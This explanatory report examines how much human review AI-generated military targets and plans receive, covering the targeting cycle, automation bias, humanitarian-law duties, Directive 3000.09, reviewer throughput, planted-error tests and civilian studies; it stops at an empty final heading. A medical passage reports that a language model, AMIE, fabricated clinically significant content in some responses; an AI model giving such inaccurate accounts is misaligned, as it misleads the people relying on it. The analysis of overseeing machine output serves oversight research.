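# How much human review do AI-generated targets and military plans receive?

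## What human approval of a machine's recommendation is supposed to involve

Armed forces use decision-support systems to help choose what to attack and which weapons to use. These systems are software that analyses data and recommends a target, a plan or an allocation of weapons, which a person may accept or reject. US forces use one called Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, and Israeli forces reportedly used another, Lavender, in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. Autonomous weapons differ from decision-support systems because, once activated, they select and engage targets without further action by an operator. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), a review from the University of Southern Denmark, describes the usual assumption that people using decision-support systems remain the ultimate decision-makers on the use of force.

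Air-defence crews have relied for decades on software that detects objects in the sky, and planners can work out an aircraft's range from a formula that uses its fuel and speed. As Nadibaidze and colleagues explain, these older tools follow fixed rules and give the same answer for the same input, so an officer who doubts the answer can redo the calculation. Newer systems rely on machine learning, which means the software derives its own rules from training examples. It labels an object a missile because the object resembles things labelled "missile" in its training data. An officer who is told that a vehicle is an enemy tank with 85% confidence, and that long-range artillery is the best response, cannot check either conclusion by redoing a calculation.

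### One target, from proposal to strike

US joint doctrine treats targeting as a cycle. A commander sets objectives, staffs develop targets that serve them, planners match weapons to targets, the commander decides, units strike, and analysts assess the result before the next round. Suppose the target is a group of military vehicles hidden in a warehouse yard at the edge of a town.

An intelligence analyst first proposes the yard as a target and opens a target package, a file recording its identity, location, military value, expected civilian harm and suggested weapon. Without decision support, the analyst builds that file by reading intercepts and comparing images. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sketches how the same step works with software. The system combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite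 images and social media posts from nearby civilians, then returns a ranked list of targets. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage (harm to civilians and civilian property), so the analyst starts with most of the file already filled in.

Other intelligence specialists then vet the candidate by checking the file against the intelligence. They check whether the yard is at the listed location, whether the vehicles are military, and how old the latest image is. They need the underlying images and intercepts to do this, because reading only the software's summary would not give them an independent check on the file.

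The next step is validation, in which targeting officers check whether a target that the intelligence supports is also one that the commander wants to attack and may lawfully attack. They compare the yard with the commander's objectives, the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when and how the military may use force) and the list of places, such as hospitals, that forces must not strike. A target that passes becomes a formal nomination, and a board drawn from the participating commands ranks it against the other nominations. Software can also produce a first version of that ranking.

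A planner now picks a weapon, and a trained analyst estimates the civilian harm it would do, based on the weapon's blast, the surrounding buildings and the number of people likely to be in them at that hour. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, the targeting analyst instead asks the system for strike options. It returns pairings of available aircraft or launchers with suitable munitions, optimised to lower the risk to civilians and friendly forces. Any estimate of civilian harm is only as good as the assumption about who is in the buildings.

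A military lawyer (a judge advocate in the US military) reads the package and advises on whether the strike would comply with the law and the rules of engagement. A commander then decides. The rules in force determine which commander, and a higher estimate of civilian harm generally moves the decision to a more senior one. The most senior person involved tends to see the least raw material and often works from a briefing or a condensed package. After approval, the crew carries out the strike but may still abort if something at the scene contradicts the package.

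Several people can therefore stop the attack, but how much protection this gives depends on whether they rely on different information. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, new intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move, and the analyst tells the system to regenerate the options using only what is already in the area. The available munition has a larger blast radius, so the system updates the collateral estimate. The targeting officer, the lawyer and the commander weigh the risk of losing the target against the added risk to civilians, but all three rely on the system's figures. If the system has mistaken a civilian convoy for a military one, review by three people gives no more protection than review by one.

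Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher whom the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned to study these tools, writes in the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that one complex system can merge analyses that people used to perform at separate steps. The person at the end then only judges whether to rely on the system, and that judgment gets harder with every step the system absorbs.

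The yard is a deliberate target as long as the vehicles stay there, meaning that staffs select and check it in advance. Once the vehicles start to leave, it becomes a dynamic target, which appears during operations and which staffs check in minutes or hours. Staffs ask the same questions about both, but dynamic targeting leaves much less time to go back to the raw intelligence. Holland Michel reports a trend towards using decision-support systems further down the chain of command, in tactical operations and dynamic targeting.

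People also sign off on machine proposals other than target lists. Nadibaidze and colleagues list developing and evaluating strategies, judging how feasible a response is, allocating resources and calculating the effects of particular weapons as other uses of these systems. A staff officer may receive three ranked plans for crossing a river, or a table that assigns forty missiles to forty targets, then approve or amend what the software proposes. Plans are harder to review than targets in one respect, because a reviewer has to judge a plan against the alternatives and may not know which ones the software left out. Whether a yard holds military vehicles can be checked by going to look.

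### When an approval counts as a check

In September 2026 Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a hearing on military AI at the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that “the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control” (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Her point was that the person making the final decision may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation.

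Rubber-stamping means giving an approval that the approver would have given whether or not the recommendation was right. An officer who signs after checking only that the target's name matches the name on the order is rubber-stamping, because a wrongly identified target would also pass that check. In a substantive review, the outcome depends on whether the recommendation is right, because the reviewer has the information, time, skill and authority to refuse it. For example, an officer might open the latest image of a yard where the file lists troop carriers. The review is substantive if the officer sends the package back because the image shows school buses, or approves it because the image shows troop carriers.

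A high approval rate is weak evidence of careful review, because a careful officer and a careless one may both approve nearly everything. If 98 of 100 recommendations are right, a careful reviewer will approve about 98. A better measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer rejects. A reviewer who faces ten wrong recommendations and rejects six has a catch rate of 60%. Calculating it requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and in war people often learn that late or never.

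Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, adds that people may do so even when other evidence contradicts the output. Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when a commander approves a strike on a bakery that the software has classed as a depot. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when nobody checks for a clinic next door because the software raised no warning.

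People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice even when it is right or better than the alternative, a tendency called algorithm aversion. An analyst who once saw the system confuse a tractor with a rocket launcher might reject all its launcher reports for a month, including the correct ones. The analyst would have a catch rate of 100% on launchers but would not be reviewing the reports, because the rejections would not depend on their merits either. A catch rate should therefore be reported with the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects.

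Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that "human-in-the-loop", the standard phrase for a required human approval, creates a false sense of security, because adding a person does not by itself reduce the risk and sometimes increases it. Her example is the catapult launch from a US aircraft carrier. The Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick, because the flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The comparison is limited because a catapult launch is the same manoeuvre repeated thousands of times, with an outcome that everyone on deck can see. Targeting lacks that repetition and prompt feedback, and an adversary is trying to deceive the sensors.

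### What the law asks of the person who approves

Two duties under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, matter most here. Those who plan or decide on an attack must take feasible precautions, which include doing everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also judge whether the attack is proportionate, and may not proceed if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out both duties. The United States never ratified it, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the duties customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

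The law measures both duties by what the decision-maker knew or could reasonably have found out at the time. A mistaken strike that kills civilians is therefore not automatically unlawful, and a decision-maker can break the law by failing to check a target that turns out to be military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so a crew under fire can do less than a staff with a week to prepare. The standard is harder to apply when a staff is short of time because it chose a high tempo, meaning a fast rate of producing and approving decisions. It would be strange to read the duty as letting a headquarters check less because it had ordered more targets per day.

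In observations printed with Holland Michel's study, the ICRC holds that people must make the legal determinations and cannot transfer responsibility for them to a program. They may use computer analysis, as they commonly do already, but relying solely on the output of one decision-support system to conclude that an object is a lawful target is, in the ICRC's view, unlikely to satisfy the obligation to assess the available information. The ICRC calls for designs and procedures that let users understand and challenge an output, check it against another source, and take the time to deliberate. It notes that armies already recognise slowing down, which they call "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

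Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that these systems strain these duties. They reject the assumption that a tool must be harmless if it only "supports" a decision. Drawing on reports about the Israeli military's systems since October 2023, they contend that software has become part of the core targeting functions of identifying, selecting and nominating targets, where someone has to distinguish fighters from civilians. If the software has in effect settled that question before a person sees the file, that person may formally approve the target without being meaningfully involved in the legally significant decision. They add that cognitive bias, system error and speed can each distort oversight further. Their case study relies on reported use, so the legal argument is better supported than the description of what any particular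 officer did.

The opposing argument is that if the law requires commanders to consider all the information reasonably available, a tool that reads more of it, faster, should help them comply. The ICRC accepts part of this argument, saying that decision-support systems may offer benefits here if militaries design and use them appropriately. Software could, for example, notice that a target is next to a clinic when a tired analyst has missed it. Kahn similarly argues that when the machine takes over technical detail, people can in principle spend more of their time on higher-level choices, including compliance with humanitarian law.

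Both sides agree that software can put more relevant information in front of a commander and that over-reliance on it is a danger. They disagree about what happens to the time it saves. Verification improves if the staff uses that time for checking. If the staff uses it to handle more targets, each target gets the same scrutiny as before or less, and reviewers now start from a conclusion produced by somebody else's model. Which of these happens depends on orders, staffing and tempo, not on the text of the law.

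### Directive 3000.09 and the systems outside it

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers the design, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise “appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force”. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions for some defensive and non-lethal systems. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, do not need this approval.

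The phrase "appropriate levels" of human judgment is flexible. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that such judgment does not require manual human control. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, objects that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the policy makes clear what level is appropriate. Kahn defends the wording as a deliberate choice that covers the whole range of systems and leaves people responsible for all of them.

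The larger problem for decision-support systems is the directive's scope, which excludes “autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems”. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that the directive therefore misses software that analyses intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action, and that policymakers have accepted this gap because they wrongly presume that shaping a decision leaves human judgment intact. They are right about stand-alone staff software, but the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does include functions that cue potential targets to operators and prioritise selected ones, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select. The policy therefore covers a cueing function built into a weapon but not a headquarters tool that produces the same cue.

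Under the policy, whether an operator selects the target determines whether a weapon needs senior review. The directive requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, and technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain. But it sets no minimum for the time or evidence behind a selection, so an operator who clicks on the top item in a list counts as having selected the target, just as one who spends an hour with the imagery does.

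Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending the directive with requirements that include naming one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or lethal recommendations, keeping readable logs of how the system reached its output, and having operators review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the cycle. The review requirement is the most demanding because it would sacrifice some of the speed that militaries buy the software for.

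On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The instruction about the directive refers to the chain of command and operational authorities but does not mention decision-support systems. A separate clause orders a policy on governing AI in national security systems generally, also within 90 days, and that policy could cover decision-support systems.

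A week later Senator Ruben Gallego sent the Pentagon six questions about the rewrite, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire that results from “targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems” (Gallego, 2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes language in the House markup of the annual defence bill that addresses the gap directly. The language would require guidelines for systems meant to “support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions” on the use of force, and it names planning, target development and the choice of weapons. That wording would cover nearly everything in the warehouse example, but it would not become binding until both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it.

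The 90 days ran out on 3 September. Nearly two weeks later, Military Times still presented the 2023 directive as the governing text, and no replacement appears to have been made public by then. NSPM-11 tells agencies to bring all relevant policies into line with it but does not name the joint targeting doctrine. On the public evidence, neither the steps a target passes through nor the directive's exclusion of stand-alone decision-support systems had changed by mid-September 2026.

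Weaker rules do apply to these tools, in the form of a 2021 Pentagon memo that lists six tenets for responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a review that the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, published in October. The auditors surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects, out of more than 300 at the Pentagon, including tools that identify targets or aid tactical decisions. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Still, four of the ten officials said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review,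 said that the tenets are in a memo and are “not a department instruction”, though the department has signalled that it wants them implemented.

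## How volume and time limit what a reviewer can check

Neither the law of armed conflict nor Directive 3000.09 sets how long a review must take, so in practice staffing and workload determine it. If c reviewers are on duty and the software sends them λ recommendations an hour, they can spend at most c/λ reviewer-hours on each one, on average, if they are to review them all without falling behind.

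*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that US Army leaders hope Maven will help firing units make 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. The targeting cell that used Maven in the exercises she studied had roughly 20 people. Probasco does not combine the two figures, but 20 people handling 1,000 recommendations an hour would have 72 seconds for each, if they did nothing else and only one person reviewed each recommendation. If an analyst, a lawyer and an officer all had to review it, each would have 24 seconds. A single commander signing all 1,000 would have 3.6 seconds for each. Lower rates also limit review time. An officer who goes from 30 approvals an hour to 80, both rates from US exercises, has 45 seconds for each approval instead of 120.

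*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, says that proper review is possible only when the number of outputs, multiplied by the time each review needs, does not exceed the reviewer time available. If a proper review takes five minutes, 20 people can do 240 an hour. If 1,000 outputs arrive each hour, the staff can add 760 an hour to a backlog, skip review for those 760, or cut each review to 72 seconds. Fatigue reduces the time available. Training, better tools and hiring increase it, but the paper argues that they cannot do so as fast as AI can increase output.

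Delays build up before a staff reaches that limit because recommendations arrive unevenly. A reviewer who needs two minutes on average can handle 30 recommendations an hour. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and widely varying review times, recommendations wait an average of 8 minutes for review to begin if 24 arrive per hour. The wait rises to 18 minutes at 27 per hour and nearly an hour at 29. An 18-minute wait hardly matters for a bunker, but a truck with a rocket launcher may have moved by then. The reviewer therefore has a reason to hurry even when the average workload is below capacity.

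*Queue & AI* (2026) models what people do under this pressure. Each extra minute spent checking one output delays all the tasks behind it, so checking adds little total delay when the queue is short and a lot when it is long. In the model, reviewers respond to a long queue by checking fewer outputs. This result is theoretical, but research on patent examiners, cited in *Flow-by-Flow*, provides some evidence that lost time matters. Examiners whose promotions cut their hours for each application searched less and granted more patents, and the average validity of those patents fell. Patent examiners work in hours, though, so the finding does not show what happens when review time falls from 120 seconds to 45.

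The arithmetic also cannot show that a fast approval is a rubber stamp. An officer needs only a few seconds to reject a target whose marker sits on a hospital. Checking whether a vehicle in a three-day-old image is still there takes longer, because someone has to find a newer image. Earlier vetting may also have caught most of the errors. The ratio c/λ does limit the work a reviewer can have done, so it rules out any account of a review that would have needed more time.

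### Measuring whether review is substantive

Militaries could publish how many recommendations their officers reject, but that figure can also mislead readers about how much review took place. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects those 100 and approves the other 900. A reviewer who rejects 100 at random, without opening any files, also approves 900, but about 90 of those are wrong. The table also includes a careful but fallible reviewer and one who approves everything.

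| Reviewer | Right recommendations approved (of 900) | Wrong recommendations approved (of 100) | Total approved | Gap between the two approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 900 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 900 | 100 points |
| Careful but fallible | 860 (96%) | 40 (40%) | 900 | 56 points |
| Rejects a tenth at random | 810 (90%) | 90 (90%) | 900 | 0 points |
| Signs everything | 900 (100%) | 100 (100%) | 1,000 | 0 points |

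The last column measures substantive review as the approval rate for right recommendations minus the approval rate for wrong ones. A difference of zero means rubber-stamping. For the reviewer who rejects at random, a tenth of the approved targets are wrong, the same proportion that the software produced. That reviewer might still look conscientious in a report to a legislature because of the 100 rejections.

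Approval rates are useful only when the system's error rate is known, because a very high approval rate can then show that review failed. A lower rate still wouldn't show that review worked. For example, if an outside audit has established that about 100 in 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and officers rejected only ten, they caught at most about 10% of the errors, even if all ten rejections were correct.

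The gap also counts the two kinds of mistake equally, though they are not equally bad. Approving a wrong target may kill a family, while rejecting a valid one may leave a launcher free to fire on a town. A commander therefore has to decide how many valid targets to give up in order to catch more of the wrong ones.

A test team can measure the two approval rates directly by planting errors. It takes recommendations it has verified as correct and alters some of them, for example by moving the coordinates to the building next door, swapping in an image of a school bus, or deleting the warning about a clinic. It then mixes the altered and unaltered recommendations into the normal flow and records which ones reviewers reject. Asking for a reason with each rejection helps separate reviewers who found the error from those who were lucky.

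A test with few planted errors gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If the true rate is 50% and the team plants 30 errors, the 95% margin of error is about ±18 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30)). A reviewer who catches 15 of the 30 could have a true catch rate between about 32% and 68%. Narrowing the margin to ±10 points takes about 96 planted errors, and ±5 points takes about 385. Even a reviewer who catches all 30 could have a true miss rate of up to about 10%.

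Testing the effect of tempo is harder because it means comparing two catch rates. With 30 planted errors at 30 recommendations an hour and another 30 at 80 an hour, the margin of error on the difference is about ±25 points. A fall from 60% to 45% would be serious in a real war, but this test could easily miss it. The team also cannot plant more errors in the same shift, because reviewers who meet a wrong file every few minutes will start looking for them. At one planted error in 50 recommendations, 30 errors require 1,500 recommendations, or about 19 hours for an officer who handles 80 an hour. Sharing the work among several officers would shorten the test, but the result would be the group's combined catch rate, which could hide one officer who catches almost nothing.

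Testing reviewers by planting a false target in a live operation risks somebody attacking it, so the test should be run in exercises or in replays of old cases whose outcome is known. Reviewers will probably catch more errors there than in a war, because they are less tired and may suspect a test. The planted errors may also be easier to spot than the software's own, unless the test team has studied how the software fails. A poor result in an exercise is therefore more informative than a good one.

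### Where the saved time goes

In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) generally favour wider use of decision-support systems, but they expect commanders who see software move information quickly to underestimate the people and time that judgment still needs. They also warn that officers who once learned to double-check may stop because they assume the system “already cross-checks everything”. According to GZERO Media (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson puts Maven's capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before large language models were added and 5,000 afterwards, and she thinks that the ability to verify is eroding. These figures are for processing targets, not approving them, and the number of people reviewing Maven's output is not public. But if 20 people were on duty around the clock, a rise from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day would cut their time per target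 from 29 minutes to under six.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, goes further and argues that compressed time systematically turns supervision into rubber-stamping. It relies heavily on the Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 Iraq war, where the operator had less than ten seconds in the engagement that destroyed an allied Tornado aircraft. That is good evidence about air defence, but it applies less well to a headquarters. A Patriot crew that thinks a missile is coming has to act before it arrives, while a headquarters with a list of fixed sites can mostly choose how long to take.

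Kahn also makes the opposing argument, that automation frees people for harder questions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco apply it to the US air tasking cycle, the 72-hour process that assigns aircraft and crews to missions. Allocating and scheduling the missions now takes 12 to 18 hours. Software could produce a schedule in minutes, and even with human review and several rounds of changes, the stage might take only a few hours. Planners could then concentrate on oversight. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also expect the military to need fewer planners, and a headquarters that uses the saved time to cut staff cannot also use it for more careful review.

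Automation can allow a large increase in the number of targets without reducing the time spent checking each one, but only up to a point. In an invented example, a target package takes an hour of staff time, 50 minutes to assemble and ten to check, and software cuts the assembly to two minutes. With the same staff and the same number of targets, the time for checking rises to 58 minutes. If the number of targets grows fivefold, each package gets 12 minutes in total, which leaves ten for checking, as before. If the headquarters also halves its staff, checking falls to four minutes. This calculation slightly overstates the benefit of the software, because an analyst who spends 50 minutes reading intercepts and comparing images will notice some contradictions, and that checking disappears with the assembly work.

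A staff can also divide its time unevenly. Twenty people reviewing 1,000 recommendations an hour have an average of 72 seconds for each, but they could spend 20 seconds on each of 900 and nine minutes on each of the other 100. *Queue & AI* connects its model to the literature on industrial inspection, which studies how to divide limited checking effort when some items are more likely to be defective than others. For targets, a sensible rule would weigh the chance of an error against the harm it would do, so a lone radar in a desert would get less time than an apartment block.

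Whether this helps depends on how well the staff can tell in advance which recommendations are dangerous. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 are wrong, and that reviewers catch 10% of errors in 20 seconds, 30% in 72 seconds and 80% in nine minutes. If every recommendation gets 72 seconds, reviewers catch 30 errors. If the staff sorts half of the wrong recommendations into the group that gets nine minutes, reviewers catch 45. If the sorting is no better than chance, only ten wrong ones land in that group and reviewers catch 17, far fewer than without sorting. Under these assumptions, the staff has to place at least 29 of the 100 errors in the nine-minute group to catch more than it would by giving every recommendation equal time.

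The software's own confidence score is a poor basis for sorting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that classifiers can report wrong classifications with high confidence, and those errors would go into the 20-second group. It is safer to sort by facts that the classifier did not produce, such as the distance to the nearest homes or the age of the latest image. In the *Queue & AI* model, reviewers also check a smaller share of outputs as the queue grows, so sorting by risk could gradually turn into skipping most of the list during the busiest hours of a war.

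### Restraint that came from limited capacity

The legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky see a danger even in correct recommendations, which they explain in "Military AI and the Specter of the Limitless War", an article in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026). Shereshevsky gives a shorter version of the argument in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026).

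Humanitarian law forbids some attacks and permits others, but it does not require a force to attack every lawful target. Armed forces have usually struck fewer targets than the law allows, sometimes out of mercy or for political reasons, and sometimes because they lacked the people to find and process more. Shereshevsky calls the most that the law allows the legal ceiling, and what a force can achieve the operational floor. He argues that decision-support systems narrow the gap between them. He imagines a human staff that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year and a system that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year, all of which could be lawful.

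Civilian deaths can rise with the number of strikes even if every strike is reviewed perfectly. Suppose each strike is expected to kill two civilians and is important enough for that to be proportionate. A hundred strikes would be expected to kill 200 civilians and 18,000 would be expected to kill 36,000, yet a perfect reviewer would have no reason to reject any of them. Reviewers ask whether each target is lawful and whether the expected harm is excessive, but nobody in the approval chain necessarily asks whether the war needs another 50 strikes that day.

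The legal part of the argument is strong, since the law plainly imposes no duty to attack. The evidence is thinner for the factual part, that a shortage of analysts limited destruction. There is decent evidence that people were once a bottleneck in producing targets. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024) describes an Israeli tool that generated 200 target options within seconds, work that would earlier have taken many analysts several weeks. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before.

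A longer target list does not automatically lead to more strikes, however, because a strike also needs an aircraft or launcher, a munition and someone willing to order it. In Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson cautions that the 1,000 strikes in Iran were not necessarily the result of AI. An air force that has prepared for a war for years can open it with a long list of fixed sites that analysts built by hand. A force short of precise targets may also keep bombing with less precision, as Second World War bomber fleets did when they burned whole cities. Shereshevsky himself leaves open whether destruction in a bitter urban war would be much lower without these systems.

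In a 2025 post about autonomous weapons, Shany and Shereshevsky partly answered their own worry. They argued that decision-support systems, unlike autonomous weapons, still leave a person free to spare a target that the law permits attacking. They also doubted that claims of widespread rubber-stamping had adequate empirical support, and Shereshevsky has since worked on an experiment that found no automation bias. These views are compatible with the argument about capacity. An officer can be free to refrain in every case, and the number of strikes can still rise a hundredfold because the officer faces that choice a hundred times as often. But that freedom does mean that software removes only one source of restraint. Where commanders still hold back for moral or political reasons, a longer target list need not produce many more strikes. The argument is most convincing for wars in which those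 reasons have already weakened, as Shereshevsky says.

As a remedy, he proposes a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that use these systems. The law could presume a strike illegal when expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. He acknowledges that states would struggle to agree on what counts as high value, and that a defender might place more fighters among civilians to exploit the threshold. A commander could also avoid a rule that applied only to strikes using software by going back to a cruder method of finding targets, even where the software would have told civilians from fighters more accurately.

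### Limits on throughput

A more direct response to overload is to limit how fast recommendations reach the people who approve them. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. The group argues that people need roughly three seconds to form a minimal picture of a situation and continue to understand more until about seven. Part of its evidence comes from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not cover defensive systems that must respond sooner.

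The proposal does not apply to staff officers who approve targets from a list. Five seconds would be far too short for them, because one officer could then approve 720 targets an hour. A useful maximum rate for a headquarters would be based on how long a proper review takes. The planted-error test could measure this. The headquarters would run the test at several speeds, find where the catch rate drops below what the commander will accept, and set the cap there. If a proper review takes five minutes, a cell of 20 would get at most 240 recommendations an hour, and the software would hold back the least important ones.

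Militaries are in a better position than many other institutions to keep the volume of AI output within what reviewers can check. *Flow-by-Flow* is about settings where anyone can submit AI output and nothing ties the volume to reviewers' capacity. In a headquarters, the same commander can control both the software's output and the number of reviewers.

A cap gives officers time to review, but they can still wait and then sign without checking. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that reviewers also need training, a display that shows the basis for a recommendation, and superiors who expect them to question it. A headquarters could also evade a cap by bundling many targets into one plan. The cap has to apply to the number of targets, because if the software presents forty pairings of missile and target as one plan, a single approval covers all forty.

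The military objection to a cap is that a force that slows itself down may lose to one that does not. The objection is persuasive when troops are under fire or a launcher is about to move, and any workable cap would need an exception for such cases. It is much weaker for a warehouse that has stood in the same place for ten years. In a major war, commanders might treat most targets as urgent, so the exception needs a record of who invoked it, how often, and what later assessments of those strikes found.

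Even a cap that protected the quality of review would do little to address Shany and Shereshevsky's concern about restraint. Twenty reviewers on duty around the clock, spending five minutes on each recommendation, could still approve 5,760 targets a day, more than a hundred times the 50 in Shereshevsky's example. A government that wanted fewer lawful strikes would have to limit the strikes themselves or the civilian harm it would accept from them.

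## Civilian experiments and records of people reviewing machine output

Psychologists have run versions of the planted-error test since the 1990s, when computers were taking over more of an airline pilot's work. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits through simulated flights that gave them chances to make errors of omission and commission. The researchers described automation bias as a shortcut in which people use the machine's cues instead of looking for information and thinking it through.

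Mosier and colleagues found that the pilots, when later explaining their decisions, tended to "remember" cues that they had expected but that had never appeared. Investigators of a mistaken strike could face the same problem, because an officer may sincerely but wrongly recall checking an image.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes a simpler experiment with 80 undergraduates. They steered a simulated aircraft with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned this half that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

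Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, catching only about 35%, even though instruments on the same screen contradicted them. Only one aided student followed none of the wrong instructions.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the others. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about six on the other 12. The aid therefore made things worse if a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the 88. A commander has to weigh missed launchers against wrongly attacked homes in a similar way.

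The students relied on the aid even though they did not think it was perfect. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more mistakes of both kinds. Telling officers that a system is fallible may therefore do little if they still think checking is the system's job.

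### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical researchers test the same thing by giving doctors cases with known answers and making some of the machine's suggestions wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls a study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on the standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

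When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The very experienced group was right more than twice as often as the inexperienced group on the misleading cases, but still got most of them wrong. The "AI" was simulated, and its 30% error rate may be far from that of a product in use, so these figures do not predict what happens in a clinic. They show how strongly a suggestion can affect a professional who has the evidence on the screen and usually reads it correctly.

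*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation in breast imaging, also found that training protects doctors, with an odds ratio of 0.09. The effect is very large, but the study had only 20 residents, who read written case descriptions instead of images.

A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether doctors trained in AI would still follow wrong advice from a model when they were free to ignore it. According to its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the researchers randomly assigned 50 participants to receive either error-free recommendations or recommendations that included some errors, and graders did not know which group each participant was in. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review,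 reports that the physicians showed significant automation bias even when the model was wrong.

Doctors do better in some settings. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists working with AMIE, a medical language model from Google, reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. Cardiologists who oversaw the model usually identified these errors, and doctor and model together produced fewer errors and better-rated assessments overall. The doctors often described the fabrications as mild, and when they questioned AMIE about one, it would correct itself. The 6.5% excludes any errors the cardiologists did not notice, so their true catch rate may be lower than it appears. Still, the trial is good evidence that specialists can review a model well when they know the subject and can question its answers.

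Routine care seems to fall between these results. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of cases led to unnecessary drugs. The clinicians therefore caught about 75% of the errors, compared with about 20% for Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists. This range is too wide to apply a catch rate from medicine to a targeting cell.

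### Workload, difficulty and rare errors

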